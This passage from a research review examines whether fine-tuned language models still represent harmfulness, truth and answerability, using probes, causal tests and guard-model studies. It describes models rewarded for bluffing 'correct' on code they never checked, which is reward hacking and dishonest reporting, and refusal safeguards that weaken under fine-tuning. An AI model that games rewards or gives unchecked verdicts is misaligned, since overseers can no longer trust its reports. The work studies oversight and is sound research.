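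A direction's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the hidden states of Pythia-1B, a small language model, its accuracy on science questions went from 84% to 85%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 23%. Most of the information needed to answer the questions was in directions that contribute little to the total variance. A distinction such as authorisation could disappear from one of these directions while barely changing the overall rank.

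Researchers can also look for compression in the weights. A weight matrix works like a set of routes, each of which reads one pattern from the hidden state and writes another, with a strength called a singular value. The list of strengths is the matrix's spectrum. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared spectra before and after 29 steps of fine-tuning in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means an identical shape, the similarity was above 0.9999 every time. One supervised run changed the weights by 29% of their original size and still scored 0.9999. (The largest singular values dominate this score. In that run, the biggest change to a single value was typically about 9% of the largest one.)

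Training changed behaviour by connecting the routes differently. Qi and colleagues split each update into a part that changes the strengths of existing routes and a part that recombines routes or adds new ones, then left out the first part. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved mathematics scores, the model stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained version. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a far larger one, lost 20 points.

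This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary fine-tuning works by shrinking a model's weight matrices onto fewer directions. It is compatible with the changes Li and colleagues found in the effective rank of hidden states, because hidden states also depend on the inputs and on how the layers combine. The model could still lose a particular distinction. A new connection could move information about authorisation to a different direction, cancel it out or stop it from affecting the decision to act, and each of these changes could leave the spectrum almost unchanged.

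The table shows how each measure responds to a clean case, assuming that a moved distinction keeps its size and takes up a previously unused direction.

| Measure | Erased | Moved | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Refit probe | Fails | Works | Works |
| Dissimilarity matrix or CKA | Changes, often slightly | No change | No change |
| Fisher information | Falls | No change | No change |
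| Effective rank | Changes, often slightly | No change | No change |
| Weight spectrum | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |

An unread distinction looks the same in every row as one that fine-tuning never touched. Only the model's behaviour tells them apart.

### Decodable but not used

The main objection to probes is that a model may not use what a probe can read. A hidden state contains much information that doesn't affect the next word, and a probe can be trained to find it. Suppose an agent holds two copies of the information about authorisation, one that is a by-product of reading the header and one that controls whether it refuses. If fine-tuning erases the second copy, a probe that reads the first will work as well as before, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the distinction is intact but unread.

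To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the direction that a probe reads and measured the effect on the model's performance. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an unusually clear example because its task has a known solution. To close a string of brackets correctly, a network has to know the most recent bracket that is still open. The paper found that probes could read this from small networks, along with two other properties, depth and distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the network's access to the most recent open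 bracket made performance collapse.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often identify a concept's broader category from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but editing the directions they found only weakly affected the words the model predicted. The same edits worked much better in two Llama models.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested a probe for truth, which is closer to what an overseer might use. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into thousands of simpler features, to rank the features in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

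Removing features on both lists switched up to 27% of the answers between true and false. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe had a much larger effect on the probe's score. An overseer could therefore see a large change in the probe's reading with little change in what the model does. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%.

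Cacioli added the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At layer 5, this strongly affected how confidently the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 16, the effect was about 35 times smaller, even though the hidden states there separated one-digit from two-digit numbers much more clearly. The layer where a probe works best may therefore be a poor place to look for the cause of what a model does.

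A model can also use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In their middle layers, the hidden states for the objects affected the answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence of erasure than it seems, and a claim of erasure should rest on several kinds of probe and a causal test.

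Causal tests can also mislead. Removing a direction may have no effect because the model also represents the distinction elsewhere, or a large effect because the direction also carries other information. Adding a direction can show that later layers respond to it, but a strong push may create a hidden state that no real request would produce. Running the same test before and after fine-tuning helps. If pushing an agent's hidden state towards "unauthorised" made it refuse before fine-tuning but has no effect afterwards, while a probe can still detect authorisation along that direction, there is good reason to call the distinction unread, meaning that it is still present but later layers no longer use it.

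The objection has less force for a monitor that blocks unauthorised requests, because the monitor only needs to read whether a request is authorised, whether or not the agent uses that information. But further fine-tuning could erase information that the agent never uses without lowering the reward, so the overseer would have to check the probe against labelled requests again after each round.

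## Can a fine-tuned model still tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

Fine-tuning can make a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. The Llama model in the opening section complied with a request to plan a bank robbery after training on everyday instructions, but still refused when it was trained for the same amount on school maths problems instead.

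A refusal rate can't show why a fine-tuned model refuses fewer harmful requests. The model may no longer distinguish a request for help robbing a bank from a request for a cake recipe, or it may distinguish them as well as before but refuse less often. In 2024 a team led by Xiangyu Qi suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but Cao and colleagues note that the team did not test forgetting.

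### Harmfulness and refusal in different places

Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The model has access to the whole request at the request's last token, and it computes the first token of its answer at the last template token.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the hidden states at these two positions. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal usually go together. The researchers separated them by looking at the models' mistakes. When a model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request was close to those for other harmful requests, but its hidden state at the end of the template was close to those for harmless requests it had also answered. The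 hidden state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the one at the end of the template whether the model will refuse.

The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests also differs from the one that separates refusals from answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In that model, harmful and harmless requests were far apart along the harmfulness direction, with a d′ of 5.01.

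To test whether the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to its hidden states changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

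That second result would be weak on its own, because a push towards refusal should favour "No" anyway. But when the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means the request is harmless. The direction seems to make the model produce words of refusal whatever they mean in context. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may capture something shallower than a decision to decline.

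They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected its internal representation of harmfulness. This suggests that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them from harmless ones. However, the training directly targeted refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning could affect the model differently.

### 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on eight aligned chat models, which developers had already trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The models came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used five training sets: three of general instructions, one of school maths problems and one of medical exam questions. They trained a low-rank adapter for each model on each set with three random seeds, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They also trained all the weights of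 two models on the general instruction sets, which produced another 18.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted a probe at every layer for both positions, using 864 requests, half of them harmful. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 576 other requests in every fine-tuned model. Retention is the share of the original d′ that a probe keeps. For each model, they took the median retention over layers from the middle of the network to just before the end.

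Two other language models judged whether each answer complied with a harmful request. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 81 of the 90 models trained on general instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on maths or medical questions. All three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on maths.

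Measured at the end of the request, the distinction survived fine-tuning in all 138 models. Retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13, and the original threshold still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly. Retention was 1.03 even in the model that complied with the most harmful requests (91.7%). Retention at this position was almost unrelated to the increase in compliance (rank correlation 0.16).

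The hidden states had moved a long way. In models whose refusals had weakened, the state at the end of a request typically moved by 0.54 times the original distance between the average states for harmful and harmless requests, and in some models by as much as 1.5 times. The probes kept working because this movement preserved the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the probes' direction.

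### The token before the answer

The results were very different at the last template token. The table gives median retention at both positions and a comparable figure for the refit probe.

| What the probe reads | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
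| Harmfulness, refit probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Request length, frozen probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In models whose refusals had weakened, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests just before the answer, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It still flagged no harmless requests, because only the harmful ones had moved. The gap between their average and the harmless average had shrunk to 0.53 of its original size, while the scatter had grown by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the measured retention of 0.38.

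The request-length probe shows how much of this loss is general rather than specific to harmfulness. Fine-tuning trains a model on answers, so some change is likely at the token where the answer begins, and the length probe lost separation there even in models that still refused. In those models, the harmfulness probe kept more of its separation than the length probe did, but it kept less in models whose refusals had weakened. Among the fine-tuned versions of each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusals had lower harmfulness retention than every version whose refusals had not weakened. Length retention completely separated these two groups for only two of the eight models.

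Harmfulness retention at this position was lower in models whose compliance rose more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, the requests that a model complied with typically sat at 0.39 just before the answer, and those it still refused at 0.62. At the end of the request, the requests it complied with were still at 0.95.

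This change came early in training. In a subset of runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention before the answer had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, and it finished at 0.45. By step 25, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Like the fast change in behaviour in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, this suggests that training pushed the model consistently, here towards a different way of beginning its answers.

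A fall in the harmfulness probe's score at the last template token may be another sign of weakened refusal rather than its cause, because the probe there may largely measure the model's readiness to refuse. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which aligned models tend to refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of them. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

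An overseer can therefore use the last template token to rank fine-tuned versions of the same model without generating any answers. The token is less useful for comparing different models. Versions of Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 even though their compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points, while five versions of Gemma retained only 0.42 to 0.50 with a rise of 8 points or less.

### How far the result reaches

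Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from everyday instruction sets, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of each source. Matching 202 pairs of requests by word count did not change the results, so length does not explain them, but other differences in style might.

The probes did worse on requests from new sources, even in the original models. AUROC at the end of the request fell from nearly 1 to between 0.83 and 0.96, and a monitor using the original threshold would have caught only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Among models whose refusals had weakened, median retention on the new requests was 0.84 at the end of the request, compared with 0.46 just before the answer. Fine-tuning may therefore slightly weaken the harder version of the distinction even at the end of the request, where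 the easy version survives.

The results cover supervised fine-tuning on five English datasets. Cao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or models above 32 billion parameters, and their adapter runs lasted only 200 steps, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a model is rewarded for completing tasks over a long training run, as the agent in the opening section was. They also tested a model that reasons before it answers. Its retention at the end of the request stayed between 1.01 and 1.04, but it mostly stopped reasoning after training on general instructions, so they could not fairly compare its refusals before and after training.

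Within those limits, the fine-tuned model seems to retain the distinction at the end of the request without fully using it. Cao and colleagues also cite evidence that harmfulness can already be decoded from base models, before any refusal training. That fits the earlier prediction that distinctions with many uses last longer.

### A guard model that stopped working

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, reached an apparently opposite result with guard models. A guard model is a language model trained to screen requests to another model by classifying them as harmful or harmless, so it would be useless if it could no longer tell the two apart.

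The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, one of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used. They read the hidden states at the last token of the input. To calculate a separation score, they divided the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless inputs by the sum of the typical spreads around those averages. The table shows each measure before and after fine-tuning, with hidden states taken from the last layer.

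| Guard model | Refusals of harmful prompts | Separation score | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of 20 harmful prompts to refusing none, and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts became indistinguishable. Hossain and colleagues' explanation, which they call the specialisation hypothesis, is that a guard model concentrates its representation of harmfulness in a few directions, which makes it efficient at classification but easy to break. In support, they found that 77% of the movement in Granite Guardian's hidden states was in the 32 directions they had identified as most relevant to safety.

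That figure shows which directions the movement was in, but not how many directions represented harmfulness before fine-tuning. The WildGuard result also undermines the explanation, because WildGuard's separation score did not fall even though 65% of its movement was in the safety directions, compared with 51% for LlamaGuard.

Other results suggest that Granite Guardian lost far more than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. None of its 20 outputs refused or complied with the harmful prompts, and the paper describes such outputs as off-topic and incoherent. CKA between the hidden states before and after fine-tuning was also 0.00. The researchers calculated it from only 64 prompts, and with so few, even unrelated sets of hidden states usually have a CKA slightly above zero. A score of 0.00 would make sense if, after fine-tuning, the last layer produced nearly the same state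 for every prompt. A numerical fault could also produce these zeros.

Such a complete breakdown is surprising after fewer than 200 training steps at a tenth of the learning rate that Cao and colleagues used for their adapters. None of their 138 models lost the distinction at the end of the request. A control probe, for example for request length, would help show whether Granite Guardian lost the harmfulness distinction in particular, as the specialisation hypothesis implies, or lost distinctions in general. Hossain and colleagues report neither such a control nor a refit probe.

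WildGuard looks more like the chat models. It refused only 1 of 20 harmful prompts after fine-tuning, down from 7, but its separation score rose slightly. The distance between its average harmful and harmless states shrank by 28%, so the spread around those averages must have shrunk by about 31% to produce that rise. The states moved closer together but were no harder to separate by this measure. Hossain and colleagues conclude in one place that fine-tuning damaged how the model used the distinction, and in another that it eroded the distinction itself. The separation score favours the first conclusion.

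But the score is only a rough guide, because it counts spread in every direction, not just along the direction that separates the classes. Suppose a hidden state has 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by 8 in one of them. A probe would have a d′ of 8, but the separation score would be only about 0.4, because the typical distance from each average is 10. Harmfulness could therefore become much easier or harder for a probe to detect while the score barely changed.

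The refusal counts are also a poor measure of whether these guard models can still classify requests correctly. The researchers counted refusals by searching the outputs for keywords, but a guard model is meant to label requests, not refuse them. Before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance, so the low refusal rate does not show that it was failing to recognise harm. Checking whether each label was correct would have been a better test.

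### Holding the hidden states in place

Hossain and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty on changes to the hidden states. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the states for 80 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and identified 32 directions in each of the layers they monitored. During fine-tuning, they added a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of Σ (wᵢ × movement along direction i)²

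The movement is the difference between the current hidden state and the original one for the same prompt. The weights wᵢ are larger for directions in which the states have larger values. The training program also adjusts λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. It raises λ when the task and the penalty pull the model's weights in opposite directions, and lowers it when they pull in the same direction.

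With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning, and its CKA with the original model was 0.98. Its hidden states still moved considerably, but those for harmful prompts stayed apart from those for harmless ones. This separation was partly built in, because the researchers measured it on the same prompts they had used for the penalty.

It is also unclear how much of the separation survived. In the main results, the distance between the averages is 11.36, or 93% of the original 12.19. Hossain and colleagues also plot the same layer separately, and there the distance is 2.80, or 14% of an original 20.39. They do not explain the difference. Both sets of figures show that the penalty prevented a complete collapse.

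Researchers tested WildGuard on prompts outside the penalty set. On four public safety benchmarks, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but fell to 3.6% when they used the penalty. By this measure, the penalty left the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. On the 20-prompt test, however, its refusal rate recovered only to 20%, below the original 35%.

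### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies trained models on ordinary instructions and compared harmful with harmless requests, but they measured at different token positions and layers. Cao and colleagues used two known positions and left the final layers out of their summary. Hossain and colleagues used the last token of the input, and their main results come from the last layer. They do not say whether a chat template followed the prompt. If one did, their measurement was closer to the position where Cao and colleagues also found large losses.

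The position where the probe was applied probably can't explain Granite Guardian's result by itself. Even just before the answer, probes in the chat models ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Granite Guardian is also a different kind of model, and its incoherent outputs suggest a different kind of failure. Most likely, ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves harmfulness decodable in chat models, but a model can occasionally break down so badly that it loses this distinction along with much else. Probing the end of the request in Granite Guardian's middle layers would show whether the distinction survived there.

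An overseer who fine-tunes a guard model should therefore not rely on the reassuring results from chat models. Testing the guard on a few hundred labelled requests after each update would have revealed Granite Guardian's failure, whatever caused it.

### Why there may be no separate region for safety

A developer might hope to protect safety by finding the part of the model responsible for the harmfulness direction that probes can read, and keeping fine-tuning from changing it. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a part exists in five Llama and Qwen models. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations, and a safety subspace would affect safety but little else.

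The researchers first subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter much more for harmful behaviour than for ordinary skills. To test this, the researchers compared the weight changes from training on maths problems with those from training on harmful answers, keeping only the part of each change that lay along the alignment directions.

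The alignment directions affected both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than random directions did. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed useful and harmful training data and removed the part of the change from fine-tuning that lay along these directions, accuracy and harmfulness both fell. They conclude that the directions reflect general learning, and that filtering them out cannot remove harmful behaviour without also reducing usefulness.

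Their figures are consistent with some specificity. In Llama 2 7B, keeping half the alignment directions preserved about 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for random directions. For the gain in maths accuracy, the shares were about 60% and 50%. The alignment directions therefore preserved more than random ones in both cases, with a larger advantage for harmfulness. These results fall some way short of showing a clean safety subspace, but they also suggest that the overlap with general learning may not be equally strong in every model.

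The researchers then compared hidden states for maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts. For each set, they found the directions that accounted for most of the variation, then measured how much these directions overlapped between sets. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, so the researchers found no region specific to harmful prompts.

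This is compatible with the near-perfect probes, because a probe can separate two classes even when their main directions overlap. Suppose harmful and harmless requests vary along the same ten directions, with a variance of 100 along each. In an eleventh direction, their averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.25. A probe on the eleventh direction would find a d′ of 8. The first ten directions account for more than 99% of the variation, so an analysis that keeps 99% would ignore the eleventh and find complete overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues also read the last token the model had generated, not the end of the request.

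Their results are therefore compatible with a readable harmfulness direction. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that these directions form a stable region dedicated to safety, which a developer could protect without affecting anything else.

The penalty that Hossain and colleagues used holds 32 directions in place. This may preserve the harmful–harmless distinction, but those directions could also carry information the model needs for its new task. Hossain and colleagues describe their method as preserving usefulness but report no score on the task the fine-tuning was meant to improve.

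## Can it still tell true from false, and what it knows from what it does not?

A harmful request usually looks harmful, which may help explain why fine-tuned chat models could still recognise one at the end of the request. Truth is usually harder to recognise from the text. To judge whether a program works, a model has to reason about it, and to judge whether it can answer a question, it needs some signal of what it has learned. Training could damage these distinctions more easily. It can also teach a model to give confident false answers, and from the outside, such a model looks the same as one that can no longer tell true from false.

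### Paying for a verdict without checking it

The code-judging reward that Bottman and Oblomkov study has three possible payments. The model earns b for answering "correct", whatever the program. It earns r for answering "buggy" and supplying an input on which the program fails, and nothing if the input doesn't reveal a bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model's inputs are valid with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. To a first approximation, training therefore favours honesty when

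pr/b > 1

One 3-billion-parameter coding model had p = 0.735 and b = 0.3. When r is 0.388, an honest attempt earns 0.285 on average, slightly less than the 0.3 from bluffing (a ratio of 0.95). Raising r to 0.817 increases the average for an honest attempt to 0.60, twice what the bluff earns.

Before this training, the model called 66% of buggy programs buggy. Under the lower reward, that share fell to 22% after 10 steps and to zero after 20. Under the higher reward, the share fell to about 50% and then rose to 74% by step 100.

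A disadvantage of 0.015 seems too small to cause such a fast collapse. Much of the early push comes from programs that really are correct, where "correct" earns 0.3 and "buggy" earns nothing. Learning to say "correct" about those programs also makes the model say it about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov include this in a fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here κ is the pull from the correct programs relative to the pull from the buggy ones, and p̃ is the success rate weighted toward programs that the model still sometimes calls correct and sometimes calls buggy. For this model κ started at about 0.9, so pr/b had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. But κ shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs. In a run with a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell to zero at first,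 then climbed back to 39% by step 100.

The simpler condition still predicts final honesty fairly well. The researchers tested it in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school maths, and every run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty above 20%. Some runs with a ratio just below 1 also recovered, because training on checked answers raised p. In four logic-puzzle runs at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85% by the end. When the researchers gave the same average reward at random instead of checking the evidence, honesty ended at 1% or less in all four runs.

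At a higher r of 3, the coding model caught 93% of buggy programs but called only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80%, so raising r further does not simply make the model more honest.

### What a probe finds after honesty collapses

Bottman and Oblomkov probed a model trained on logic puzzles, not the code models. In each puzzle, the model is given some facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. The answer "derivable" earns b even without a valid proof, so it plays the same role as "correct". The answer "underivable" earns r only with a list of everything that does follow.

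Before this training, the model was about 99% honest on puzzles with proofs two levels deep. In ten training runs, it came to call practically every puzzle derivable. A probe of the last prompt token, fitted before training, still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones in those models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, because their scores had moved past the cutoff but generally stayed below those of the derivable puzzles.

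The run with the lowest ratio, 0.40, shows how much the choice of probe matters. At its original cutoff, the old probe classified 50.8% of puzzles correctly, barely better than guessing. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.916 corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and moving the cutoff would raise its accuracy to about 84%. A newly fitted probe reached 97.5%, close to the old probe's 99% before training. The distinction therefore largely survived training, but the old probe no longer detected it at its original cutoff, partly because the model's representation of it had changed.

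It is less clear that the probe detects truth. Before training, the model's verdicts were almost always right, so a probe fitted then could have learned to detect the verdict the model was about to give. After the collapse, the verdicts were nearly all the same, so a probe that detected only the final verdict would have scored about 0.5. But the model might still lean less strongly towards "derivable" on underivable puzzles, and the probe could be detecting that. Either way, the hidden states still differ between derivable and underivable puzzles, though probes alone can't show that the model uses this difference.

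The researchers found much the same on harder puzzles, with proofs three levels deep. The original probe was only 90% accurate on these, and new probes on the collapsed models were 88% to 90% accurate. The reward seems to have removed little of the distinction, even where it was already harder to read.

### Measuring answers and probes on the same scale

Comparing a probe's AUROC with the share of answers a model gets right can mislead, because a model that always gives the same answer may still be more confident when that answer is correct. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoids this by scoring answers and probes the same way. For a true-or-false question, the model's score is the log-probability it assigns to "true" minus the log-probability it assigns to "false". Laubrock calculates an AUROC from these scores and converts it to d′ by reversing the formula given earlier.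 A general tendency to answer "false" doesn't affect this d′. A negative value means the model leans towards "true" more strongly for false statements than for true ones.

The study compared base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, from six families, with their post-trained versions. (Post-training is the whole sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant.) In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. For Gemma 3 12B's answers on the textbook summaries, d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

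The probes may show only that hidden states preserve the vocabulary that distinguishes one author from another, not that the models had worked out who wrote each text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe. Many base models also answered poorly, so post-training can't be the main reason the models' answers didn't reflect the information in their hidden states.

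The changes occurred in similar places to those in the harmfulness result. At the tokens of the text itself, probes transferred between a base model and its post-trained version lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average. At the last token before the answer, they lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Newly fitted probes also did worse there after post-training in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts. Post-training had therefore partly changed how the models represented the distinction at that token, and in some models it had also weakened the distinction.

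Laubrock then tested whether a little relevant training could connect the answers to this information. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, had a d′ of −0.06 on the newspaper articles after training on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and 2.18 when the training also included 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. On the chat messages, adding the judgments lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58. The features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in the same way in chat. An overseer who trains a model to judge one kind of text better can therefore make it judge another kind worse.

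### When fine-tuning improves the answers

The second task used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", half of them true and half false. A third task used statements about varied facts, without negation. The table gives d′ before and after post-training, with new probes for each version of a model. The test can register a d′ of at most 4.54.

| Model | Negated statements, probe | Negated statements, answers | Varied facts, probe | Varied facts, answers |
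|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 → 3.46 | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 → 4.54 | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 |

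Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model, but several of these models answered badly when asked whether the statements were true. Post-training greatly improved the answers in four families. The models in these families already encoded the distinction before fine-tuning, but their answers depended on it only afterwards. The results for the two Gemma base models are less certain because those models gave most of their probability to words other than "true" and "false".

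Negation seems to have been part of the problem. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it were detecting only whether the city and the country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly in both models.

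A probe can also miss a change in representation if its score is already at the maximum. Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, only at the tokens of the statement. At layer 12, this transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, the same method transferred at most 23%, and the tokens after the statement accounted for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself, even though the probe scored 4.54 before and after.

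The training data may explain why post-training helped with negation and not with authorship. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none asking whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a model's use of distinctions that affect the training objective. However, a phrase search can miss examples and doesn't establish a cause.

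### A possible loss in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is the most likely case of a real loss. On varied facts, the d′ for separating true from false statements fell from 1.61 to 1.34 for its answers and from 1.89 to 1.64 for its probes. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 91% of the time before post-training and 88% afterwards.

Laubrock trained a new probe for each version, so a change of direction can't explain the fall. If the model had only stopped using the information, the probe should have kept its score. The score for the answers had already fallen to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages lowered it almost no further. Newly trained probes also did worse on the authorship task when applied to the post-trained OLMo 3 just before the answer, with d′ down by 0.41 on newspaper articles and 0.70 on textbook summaries.

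The loss is partial, though, since the probe kept 87% of its d′. The evidence for it is also modest. In the other five families, probe scores for varied facts changed by between −0.13 and +0.14, so a fall of 0.25 is unusual but not far outside that range. Laubrock also measured the loss at only one depth and one token position, and the information could survive at others.

A model has to know varied facts to judge them, whereas the negated statements used simple geography. The probe's d′ for the negated statements was still 4.31 after post-training, so OLMo 3 could evidently still represent the difference between true and false when it knew the facts. It may have forgotten some facts, or it may now retrieve them later. The post-trained version is a reasoning model and normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but this test measured its preference for the next word. Probing the model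 again after it had reasoned would help to separate these explanations.

### Questions the model cannot answer

An overseer also needs to know when a model is guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally teach a model to guess, because the training answers may contain facts it never learned. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) sampled five answers to each question from Llama 3.2-3B before fine-tuning it. The model got none of the five right on 67% of the questions in a medical set, 48% in a general set and 14% in a science set. Standard fine-tuning then trains the model to give the target answer to every question in the same confident form. Tests that count only correct answers reinforce this, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never earns credit.

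In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning removes a model's distinction between questions it can and cannot answer, or only the habit of expressing it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from HotpotQA, and the model then admitted much less often that it could not answer. Probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions at every layer of the fine-tuned model, even when they had been trained before fine-tuning and were reused without adjustment. The result was the same whether the researchers had trained an adapter or all the weights, so the model seems to keep the distinction without using it when it answers.

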